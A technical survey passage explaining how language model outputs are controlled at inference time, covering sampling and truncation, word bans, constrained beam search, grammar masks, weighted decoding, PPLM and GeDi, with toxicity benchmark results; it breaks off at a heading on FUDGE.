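# Controlling language models at inference time, from guided decoding to activation steering

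## How a language model picks words, and where control can be applied

Inference-time control means steering what a trained language model writes while it generates text, without training it again. A company might want its chatbot to avoid slurs, or a novelist might want a story generator to keep a gloomy tone, and retraining a large model for every such wish takes data and computing time. Some control methods forbid particular words, others shift the probabilities of all words, and more recent ones alter the numbers that the network computes internally. The wider field is called controllable text generation. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, say that the text must meet a given condition, such as a sentiment or a safety standard, while staying fluent, helpful and varied.

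### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a context, meaning all the tokens so far, the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

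Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the context is "The service was" and only three tokens can follow: "terrible", "slow" and "fine", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by the sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 1 makes one token e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as another, and a gap of 2 makes "terrible" about 7.4 times as probable as "fine". Adding log c to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against every other token by c.

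Decoding is the step from these probabilities to actual text. The procedure picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the network again, so the probability of a whole text x is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "terrible". Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that this produces generic and often repetitive text, so most systems instead sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Plain sampling occasionally draws an odd token that spoils the sentence, because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such tokens, and their tiny probabilities add up.

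One remedy is to lower the temperature τ, the number by which the decoder divides every logit before the softmax. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between logits and so favours the leading tokens. Another remedy is truncation, which removes the tail altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps "terrible" and "slow" in the toy example, because 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910.

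| | terrible | slow | fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Top-k with k = 2, or nucleus with p = 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

The two kinds of truncation agree here but can differ in real text. A small k discards most of the reasonable words when there are hundreds of them, and a large k lets in nonsense when only one or two words are reasonable. The size of the nucleus changes with the shape of the distribution. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical justification for truncation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language, which the model only approximates.

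### Inside the network

The model computes the logits in its last step, but control can also be applied earlier. Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, or blocks, usually numbering from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each block then computes two updates to that vector. An attention step adds information from earlier positions in the text as a weighted sum, with larger weights on positions more relevant to the current one. A feedforward step uses a small network to process each position separately.

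Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) set out in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output of layer l) + (feedforward output of layer l)

The running total h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises h (rescales its entries to a standard range) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The result is the vector of logits. All the vectors the network computes along the way, including the residual stream, are called its activations.

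Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers pass information to one another by adding to the stream and reading from it, and whatever one layer adds persists until another removes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls the stream the only channel between components across layers and positions.

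The residual stream is an obvious place to intervene. Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector v to the stream after the last layer shifts each token's logit by the dot product of v with that token's row of the unembedding matrix U. This shift is easy to compute and is the same in every context. If v is added halfway up the stack instead, every later layer takes the altered stream as input, and attention carries the change forward to later positions. The effect on the logits then depends on the context and cannot be computed from v alone.

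### The policy, and four places to intervene

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each next token in each context. The term comes from reinforcement learning. A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, completely determine its policy. An inference-time control changes the probabilities that the decoder draws from without changing the weights. These changed probabilities make up the effective policy. Temperature is one such control. In the toy example, the policy gives "terrible" a probability of 0.665, and a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 0.867 in the effective policy.

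The simplest intervention at the output is to forbid a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. Banning "terrible" changes the toy distribution to 0.731 for "slow" and 0.269 for "fine". This blocks the word but not the negative sentiment, since most of the freed probability goes to "slow", which is also a complaint.

A gentler option is to reweight the logits. Adding 2 to the logit of "fine" gives it the same probability as "terrible", 0.422, and leaves 0.155 for "slow". The hard part is then deciding how much to add to which token in which context. Classifiers or other language models can supply those numbers.

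Altering activations means changing the residual stream or another internal vector before the model computes any logits. This requires access to the network's internals, whereas bans and reweighting need only its output scores. But one change can affect a whole family of related words without anyone listing them.

The training-time alternative to all of the above is to change the weights, for instance by fine-tuning on new examples, which gives the model a new policy in every context. The other alternative, prompting, changes only the context and, through it, the activations. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts prompting as an inference-time method, along with decoding algorithms and the manipulation of internal vectors.

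### The shared target

Behind most of these methods lies one goal. Let a be the attribute that someone wants, such as positive sentiment, and x a complete text. The model supplies p(x), its ordinary distribution over texts. The goal is to sample from p(x | a), the distribution of the model's texts given that they have the attribute. Bayes' rule splits it into two factors:

p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

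The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The denominator p(a) is the same for every text, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) adapted this method from image generation, where researchers had attached a classifier to an existing generator. The method is attractive because the two factors can come from different models. An existing language model provides p(x), which keeps the text plausible. A discriminator provides p(a | x), using a classifier that estimates whether a text has the attribute. The discriminator can be far smaller than the language model.

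Generation runs token by token, so the formula needs a token-by-token version:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · p(a | x₁ … xₜ)

In the toy example, the model gives "terrible" 7.4 times the probability of "fine". When the attribute is positive sentiment, "fine" becomes the more likely word only if a text that starts "The service was fine" is more than 7.4 times as likely to turn out positive as one that starts "The service was terrible".

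That last factor is the hard one to estimate, because the attribute belongs to the finished text and the decoder has only its beginning. "The service was terrible" may continue "until the new owners arrived, and now we eat there every week". The exact value of p(a | x₁ … xₜ) is an average over every possible continuation, weighted by the model's probability for each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to generate, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) call this average the expected attribute probability and treat guided decoding methods as different ways of approximating it. Some methods train a model to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished text will have the attribute, and others sample several continuations and score them.

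Many methods also include a control strength ω, which *Air-Decoding* (2023) writes as an exponent on the attribute factor:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · p(a | x₁ … xₜ)^ω

At ω = 0 the formula gives the original model's distribution, and at ω = 1 it is Bayes' rule. Larger values give the attribute more weight than Bayes' rule does, which produces an exaggerated version of the conditional distribution. In terms of logits, the method adds ω · log p(a | x₁ … xₜ) to each candidate's score. A ban is the extreme case, where the attribute probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Activation steering fits this scheme more loosely, since it is used for the same purpose but adds a fixed vector instead of computing p(a | x).

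### Measuring the effect and the damage

A control method can succeed at its attribute and ruin the text, so experiments usually report some measure of each. The common stand-in for fluency is perplexity, which says how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity(x) = p(x)^(−1/n)

or one over the typical probability per token, taking the geometric mean. If every token in a text had probability 0.090, like "fine" above, the perplexity would be 11.1; at 0.665 it would be 1.5. Lower normally counts as better, with some caveats. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing figures from models that divide text into tokens differently. Holtzman and colleagues argue that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, not the lowest possible one, because a sentence repeating itself in a loop is very predictable. The toy example suggests a further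 problem. "The service was fine" is every bit as fluent as "The service was terrible", yet the model finds it more surprising, so a rise in perplexity may partly reflect the change that someone asked for.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions directly. If p is the original next-token distribution and q the controlled one, then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

KL(q ‖ p) is zero when q and p are identical and grows as q puts more weight on tokens to which p gives little. For the toy ban on "terrible" it is log(1 / 0.335), or about 1.09 with natural logarithms, and no other distribution that avoids "terrible" gets closer to the original. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is infinite in this case because p gives weight to a token that q rules out. Dathathri and colleagues use KL divergence during generation to penalise changes that move the output too far from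 the unmodified model's.

Much of the early work concerned toxicity, and two scores for measuring it became standard. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced both, along with a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model under test continues each opening 25 times. Perspective API, an automated service for rating online comments, then gives each continuation a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that a reader would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. The toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

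These are worst-case measures, so they can be high even when toxic output is rare. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 40%; at 5% it would be 72%. *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, notes that both scores also rise with the number of samples. A score from 10 continuations is therefore not comparable with one from 25. The scorer, Perspective API, will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and anyone repeating these measurements after that will need a different classifier.

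## Banning and requiring words, from 2017

The simplest inference-time control is a blocklist, a set of words that the model must not write. Before choosing each token, the decoder sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. In the toy example, banning "terrible" this way left probabilities of 0.731 for "slow" and 0.269 for "fine".

Banning words is difficult in practice because the mask acts on tokens, and many words span several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token also rules out the word "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. A more careful filter, like the one Gehman and colleagues built, allows "cat" and forbids "atonic" only when it would complete the listed word. But by then the decoder has already written "cat" and must finish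 the word or sentence some other way.

Word forms cause similar problems. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on a card. One of their methods banned every token that shared a prefix with the stem of a forbidden word. For a card that included the phrase "per la miseria", this method removed 2,171 tokens, because the phrase contains the short words "per" ("for") and "la" ("the").

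This collateral damage grows as the list of banned words gets longer. Paech and colleagues tried to suppress up to 8,000 words and phrases that Gemma 3 12B overuses in fiction. With plain token bans, a writing-quality score out of 100 fell to 28 on the longest list, and the text became repetitive and incoherent. Their alternative lets the model write until a complete forbidden phrase appears, then backs up to the phrase's first token, divides that token's probability by as much as 10¹⁰ and samples again. At full strength, this removed all the listed phrases without lowering the quality score, but the backing up cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

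### Requiring words

Requiring a word is harder than forbidding one, because the decoder must also choose where to put it. Forcing the word in immediately may disrupt the sentence, but the word may never come up if the decoder waits. The problem arose in machine translation, where clients may require particular terms. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial sentences, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best k. A partial sentence containing an improbable required word would be dropped at once.

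Grid beam search, which Hokamp and Liu (2017) introduced in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, keeps a separate beam for each number of required tokens already placed. The beams form a grid, with the length of the sentence, t, running across and the number of required tokens placed, c, running upwards. The algorithm fills the cell at (t, c) with candidates of three kinds:

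1. A sentence from (t − 1, c) adds a token from the model's own distribution and stays in its row.
2. A sentence from (t − 1, c − 1) starts a required phrase that it does not yet contain, and so moves up a row.
3. A sentence from (t − 1, c − 1) that is partway through a required phrase adds the next token of that phrase.

The algorithm scores all the candidates with the model's ordinary probabilities and keeps the best k. Once a sentence has begun a required phrase, it must continue that phrase to the end. Only sentences in the top row, which contain every required token, can count as finished. Each sentence competes only with others that have placed as many required tokens, so the algorithm no longer drops a sentence with an improbable required word in favor of sentences that leave the word out.

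Hokamp and Liu simulated an editor who, in each round, supplied up to three words missing from the translation. In English–German translation, three rounds raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 18.44 to 43.92. Part of that rise was inevitable because the supplied words came from the reference. A fairer test used term lists extracted automatically from other translations of software texts. These added about 2 points for German and French and almost 14 for Portuguese, where the original system covered the subject poorly.

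The drawback is that C required tokens need C + 1 beams, so the work grows with every token added. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) instead divides a single beam of fixed size. Candidate sentences that contain the same number of required tokens form a bank, and each bank gets an equal share of the beam's slots. If a bank has too few candidates, its spare slots go to neighbouring banks. For example, with five slots and four required tokens, each of the five banks is due one slot. At the start, no sentence can contain two or more required tokens, so the banks for zero and one required tokens share all five slots.

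To help partial sentences gain required tokens, the algorithm always considers the ones each sentence is missing alongside the most probable continuations. For a sentence of N tokens, the work is proportional to N · k, compared with N · k · C for grid beam search. Translation took about 0.6 seconds per sentence however many words the user required, roughly three times as long as without constraints. A small beam still has few slots to divide, and with five slots and four randomly chosen required words, translations scored worse than unconstrained ones.

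Both algorithms guarantee that a word appears, but not that it makes sense there. Post and Vilar translated a German sentence meaning "One is said to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin". When they required "powerful", the system replaced "high-ranking" with it. When they required "weak", it produced "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin." In languages with many word endings, the required form also may not agree with the words around it. Jon, Aires and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages*, found that agreement accounted for 46% of the errors of a constrained English–Czech system. To fix this, they trained a model to take the dictionary form of a word and inflect it to fit.

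### Weighting words instead of banning them

Weighted decoding replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a finite bonus or penalty. In its simplest form, the decoder computes

new logit of token i = uᵢ + ω · f(i)

where f(i) is a score for the token, such as 1 if it is on a word list and 0 otherwise, and ω is the control strength. A positive ω promotes the listed words and a negative one discourages them. A decoder can add several such terms at once, one for each list.

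Vocabulary shifting learns the scores from data instead of taking them from a list. Gehman and colleagues froze GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and gave it web documents from the most and least toxic 2% of a large collection. They trained two scores for every token in the vocabulary, one for its association with toxic text and one for its association with non-toxic text. During generation, the decoder multiplies the non-toxic scores by a strength β and adds them to the logits.

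If these scores are −0.5 for "terrible", 0 for "slow" and +0.5 for "fine", the toy logits of 2, 1 and 0 all become 1 at β = 2, and each word has a probability of one third. At β = 3 the probability of "fine" rises to 0.506 and that of "terrible" falls to 0.186. Fluency fell only slightly in Gehman and colleagues' test, where perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 18.04 to 19.00 at β = 3.

However, the scores are the same in every context, so a penalty on "terrible" applies equally to an insult and a message of condolence. Learned scores can also reflect coincidences in the training data. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a bias over the vocabulary, trained for accuracy, that suppresses fragments such as "reet", from "street". The suppressed tokens "are not 'wrong' in isolation", but the words containing them happened to occur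 in lower-quality continuations.

### The 2020 test on toxic language

RealToxicityPrompts made it possible to measure how well such methods work. Gehman and colleagues collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became the openings, of which 77,272 non-toxic and 21,744 toxic ones remained after cleaning. GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of each opening, each up to 20 tokens long. The word filter used a public list of profanity and slurs, and vocabulary shifting used β = 3.

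| | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic openings | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Neither method came close to solving the problem. The toxicity probability is a worst-case measure over 25 continuations, but a rough conversion suggests that the improvement in a typical continuation was also small. If every non-toxic opening carried the same risk and the continuations were independent, the word filter would have lowered the chance that a single continuation is toxic from about 2.6% to 2.2%.

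The main reason is that people can express contempt or a threat in ordinary words. A list of swearwords would not catch "People like you should go back where you came from". The scores probably also overstate how well the filter worked. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and may miss subtler harm, so removing those words can lower the score more than the harm. They also found 327 openings from which every model they tested, including the controlled ones, produced at least one highly toxic continuation. Some of these were innocuous and simply ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

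In the Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues measured more directly how much meaning gets past a ban, using 194 cards. Without constraints, only 34% of the descriptions by a small Gemma 3 model obeyed the rules. Instructions in the prompt raised this to 91.2%, and the two versions of the ban raised it to 96.4% and 98.5%. Readers still guessed the target word 38% of the time under a ban, against 23% when the models had only followed instructions. The groups were small, with eight annotators and 80 cards in total, so the gap is uncertain. But the models could clearly still convey the idea in other words under a ban, as the game requires. For the same reason, banning a list of slurs does little against hostility.

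### The dead-end problem

Even a complete list would leave a different problem, which affects any constraint on the finished text that the decoder enforces one token at a time. Suppose the model can open a text in two ways, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Weighted by probability, only 1% of the continuations after A satisfy the constraint, compared with 90% after B.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
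|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of continuations that satisfy the constraint | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| True conditional probability | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Probability under a step-by-step mask | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two products add up to 0.099, so B accounts for 0.09 / 0.099, or 91%, of the model's texts that satisfy the constraint. A step-by-step mask removes only tokens that make a valid text impossible. Both openings can still lead to a valid text, so the mask removes neither and the decoder picks A 90% of the time. Later masks then force the text into the 1% of continuations that satisfy the constraint. The result is valid, but often something the unconstrained model would almost never write.

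In terms of Bayes' rule, whenever the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint is above zero, the mask replaces it with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be, using an example with strings of five binary digits. A string starting with 0 must contain only zeros, while a string starting with 1 may continue freely, so 17 strings are valid. If the model gives all strings equal probability, each valid one should come up 1/17 of the time, but a mask produces 00000 half the time.

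One exact remedy is rejection sampling, which generates texts without the constraint and discards those that break the rule. In the example with A and B, this takes about ten attempts on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of attempts has no guaranteed limit and that a strict format may need far too many. The alternative is to estimate how each opening is likely to end. Researchers began attaching classifiers to language models for this purpose in 2019.

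### Grammar masks for structured output

Masks are most widely used in software that needs the model's answer in a fixed format. The usual format is JSON, a notation of nested labels and values in which one missing bracket makes the whole output unreadable. In grammar-constrained decoding, a set of formal rules defines all valid outputs. As the model writes, a parser works out which tokens can still lead to a valid output, and the decoder masks the rest. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rely on this technique. Each accepts only part of the standard language for describing JSON formats, and none produced valid output for a 369-field format for company filings.

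An output can follow the grammar and still be wrong. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model puts most of its probability on words outside the grammar, such as "great" and "huge". The decoder picks "real" from the improbable words that remain, and the output becomes "real disaster" instead of the correct answer, "major success".

Researchers have tried several ways to correct the distortion:

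- **Predicting validity.** Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. From the parser's state and the candidate token, it estimates the probability that the finished text will be valid, and the decoder adds the logarithm of that estimate to the token's logit. On 14 grammars for a programming task, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer, in KL divergence, to the true conditional than masking alone, at nearly the same speed. On four database queries the gains were less consistent, and plain masking remained best on one.
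- **Following several texts at once.** *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses a simpler model that can look ahead exactly, and combines it with a sampling method that repeatedly reweights a group of partial texts.
- **Drafting first.** In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the model writes a free draft and then produces the formatted answer with the draft in its context. The draft makes valid continuations more probable before the mask applies. On school mathematics problems under a strict JSON format, this raised the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters from 15.24% to 39.0%.
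- **Retraining.** Tuccio and colleagues train the model itself to give more probability to good outputs within the grammar. This improved results by 9.8 points on average over the same mask on the original model, but it changes the weights and so is no longer purely an inference-time control.

Researchers still disagree about how much harm masks do in practice. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking for structured output lowered accuracy in most of the open-weight models and tasks it tested, with or without a mask, while recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models and attributed most of the reported losses to differences in prompts and formats. When it held both constant, masking matched or beat unconstrained decoding.

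Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed chain of reasoning, a mask cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that fits the format. At each step the decoder divides the probability of every permitted token by the total for all permitted tokens, which is at most 1, so no permitted text becomes less probable. Masking therefore does at least as well as the unconstrained model when invalid answers count as wrong, but because of the dead-end problem it can still fall far short of the true conditional. Suppose the correct answers are exactly the valid texts that begin with B. The unconstrained model writes one of them 9% of the time and the masked model 10%, whereas the true conditional would give 91%. The proof does not cover constraints that exclude the correct answer or interfere with the reasoning before it.

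### Word scores in 2026

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) revives weighted decoding in a more refined form called SWAI, which needs only labelled texts and a table of word counts. SWAI takes the ratio of each token's odds in texts with the wanted attribute to the token's odds in the other texts. It then divides the logarithm of that ratio by its standard error, so that rare tokens do not get high scores by chance. If the two sets of texts are the same size, a token that occurs 30 times in the wanted texts and 10 times in the others scores about 3.0. With counts of 3 and 1 in sets a tenth as large, it scores about 0.95.

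At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies their odds relative to the other tokens by about 4.5. Unlike vocabulary shifting, the method never promotes a token that the model ranks as implausible in the context.

An and colleagues compared SWAI with three alternatives on Llama base models: a written instruction, GeDi, which reweights tokens with a second language model trained on labelled text, and DExperts, which uses a pair of such models. GPT-4o judged whether each text had the requested reading level (elementary, intermediate or advanced) or politeness (polite, neutral or impolite). The figures for the model with eight billion parameters were:

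| | Reading level: accuracy | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Politeness: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 11.99 | 56.7% | 18.58 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.88 | 22.1% | 51.97 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.12 | 68.8% | 15.62 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.88 | 77.2% | 25.92 |

SWAI was the most accurate on both reading level and politeness. It also had the lowest perplexity on reading level, but its perplexity on politeness was well above DExperts', so the extra control may have reduced fluency somewhat. The two methods were close on toxicity, where the task was to generate both toxic and non-toxic text. SWAI had slightly higher accuracy (78.3% against 76.9%), while DExperts had a higher F1 score (0.585 against 0.552), which accounts for both missed cases and false positives.

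The reading-level result seems to hold with other judges. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave SWAI almost the same accuracy as GPT-4o did, and three human annotators recognised the intended level in 63% to 78% of cases. The accuracy also depends on the table of scores. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points.

The comparison with prompting is much weaker evidence. A base model has no training in following requests, so its near-chance results on three reading levels when given instructions are unsurprising. The experiment does not show whether SWAI would beat a plain request to an instruction-tuned model, which most users would try first.

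The table has a familiar flaw in that the 50 tokens it associates most strongly with toxic text include "black", "woman" and "she" as well as the expected obscenities. The non-toxic list includes "government", "million" and "company", so using such a table to reduce toxicity partly pushes the model towards the vocabulary of news reports.

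## Guiding generation with a classifier, from 2019

A classifier trained on labelled examples can often detect a threat made in polite words, which a blocklist would miss. Its score can serve as p(a | x) in Bayes' rule, but most classifiers score whole texts, while the decoder chooses one token at a time.

### PPLM and the classifier's gradient

Dathathri and colleagues published an early solution in December 2019. Their method, PPLM (short for Plug and Play Language Models), changes what the language model has stored about the text so far. In each attention step, every earlier position supplies two vectors. Its key determines how much weight the current position gives it, and its value is the information that enters the weighted sum. The model keeps all these keys and values in memory so that it need not compute them again for each new token. If H stands for the whole store, PPLM chooses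 each token in three steps:

1. The model runs forward as usual, and the classifier estimates p(a | x) from the result.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of log p(a | x), which is the direction in which a change to H would raise the classifier's estimate fastest. PPLM moves H a small distance that way and leaves the model's weights alone.
3. The model runs forward again with the altered H, and the decoder draws the next token from the new probabilities.

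PPLM repeats the second step 3 to 10 times for each token. If ΔH is the accumulated change, which starts at zero, each repetition applies the update

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here g is the gradient with respect to ΔH, ‖g‖ is its length, and the step size α sets the control strength. At γ = 1 every step has length α, and at γ = 0 a steeper gradient produces a longer step.

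The classifier can be as simple as a list of topic words, where p(a | x) is the total probability that the model gives them as the next token. Another version is a single layer of about 4,000 weights that predicts sentiment from the average of the model's final-layer vectors. A gradient cannot pass through a random draw, so PPLM feeds the model a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and classifies the result.

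Raising the probability of the listed words also raised the probability of related words. In one text steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list.

Following the gradient is risky because it leads to anything that raises the classifier's score, including the classifier's mistakes. Dathathri and colleagues warned that unchecked guidance soon produces "adversarial or fooling examples", which score well but are not realistic text. They added two safeguards. The first is a penalty in the update itself, equal to 0.01 times the KL divergence between the altered and the original next-token distributions. The second, geometric-mean fusion, mixes the two distributions before the decoder draws a token:

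p_final ∝ p_altered^m · p_original^(1 − m)

They found that values of m between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 after the update but only one in a million in the original model. With m = 0.9, its probability falls to about 0.03 before rescaling, so the fusion makes odd choices less likely without ruling them out.

In the experiments, PPLM steered a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Human annotators judged whether each text had the requested topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. In the table, "ranking" means generating several texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest.

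| | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) | Perplexity (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2 with ranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| PPLM | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| PPLM with ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

The gradient accounts for most of the gain on topics. On sentiment, ranking unaltered texts worked about as well as the gradient, and combining the two worked much better than either alone. The sentiment results also show that perplexity can be a very misleading measure of fluency. PPLM without ranking lowered the human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, while perplexity hardly changed.

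PPLM edited activations about three years before researchers took up steering vectors, so the field did not move steadily from adjusting outputs to editing activations. Early results even favoured editing activations. A baseline that reweighted the output probabilities got the sentiment right in only 18.9% of texts, no better than GPT-2 alone. PPLM differs from a steering vector mainly in that it computes a new change for every token of every text instead of reusing the same one.

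PPLM also had the lowest toxicity of the three decoding methods in the 2020 test on RealToxicityPrompts. Its toxicity probability was 0.17 on non-toxic openings and 0.49 on toxic ones, compared with 0.48 and 0.88 for GPT-2. But PPLM produced only 10 continuations per opening, while the other methods produced 25. If the continuations of each opening are independent, PPLM's scores with 25 could have been as high as 0.37 and 0.81. Those scores are close to the ones for vocabulary shifting, which needs far less compute, so PPLM's lead over that method may have been much smaller than it looked.

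The reason for the smaller sample was PPLM's cost. Each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation that gradient guidance needs and make its output more fluent. Several later methods represent the whole response as continuous numbers, follow the gradient of a score that combines fluency with the attribute, and convert the result back into tokens. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, argue that these continuous steps change the text too little at a time. In their method, the model first writes a complete response, and the classifier's gradient is then used to pick a token for each position that would raise the score. The picked tokens may not form a readable sentence, so the model writes the response again with a penalty on tokens whose meaning is far from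 the picked ones. After several rounds, the method keeps the best response. It gave better control than earlier gradient methods at similar or better fluency, and took half the time.

### GeDi: two passes for the whole vocabulary

Classifying every candidate token and reweighting the model's probabilities would be more direct than following a gradient. But an ordinary classifier needs a separate pass for each candidate, or tens of thousands of passes per token of output. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) computes all the scores in two passes per token.

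Their discriminator is itself a small language model. Its training texts each begin with a code for their label, such as positive or negative, so it learns how probable each next token is under either label. During generation, GeDi runs this model twice on the text so far, once with each code. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(a | x₁ … xₜ) = p(a) · p(x₁ … xₜ | a) / [p(a) · p(x₁ … xₜ | a) + p(ā) · p(x₁ … xₜ | ā)]

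Here ā is the opposite attribute. Suppose both labels are equally common and "fine" has a probability of 0.30 as the first word of a positive text and 0.10 as the first word of a negative one. The attribute probability for "fine" is then 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A discriminator trained on film reviews may favour a word such as "cinematic", but if it does so equally under both codes, the attribute probability is 0.5 and the guidance does not favour the word.

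This cancellation let Krause and colleagues use a model trained on film reviews to control the tone of text from the larger GPT-2 XL, while the passages still resembled books. When they generated text directly from the smaller model, it tended to turn any opening into a film review. Their method also controlled sentiment slightly more strongly than PPLM.

GeDi departs from exact Bayesian conditioning in several ways. It averages the log-probabilities over the length of the text, which Krause and colleagues found more robust. Without averaging, small differences build up over a long text. For example, 20 tokens that are each 1.2 times as probable under the positive code bring the estimate to 97%. GeDi also sets the control strength ω, the exponent on the attribute probability, above 1, so the output would not follow p(x | a) even if the discriminator were perfect. Finally, it filters out many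 of the tokens with low attribute probabilities.

The gain in speed was large. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

### FUDGE: predicting how a text will end

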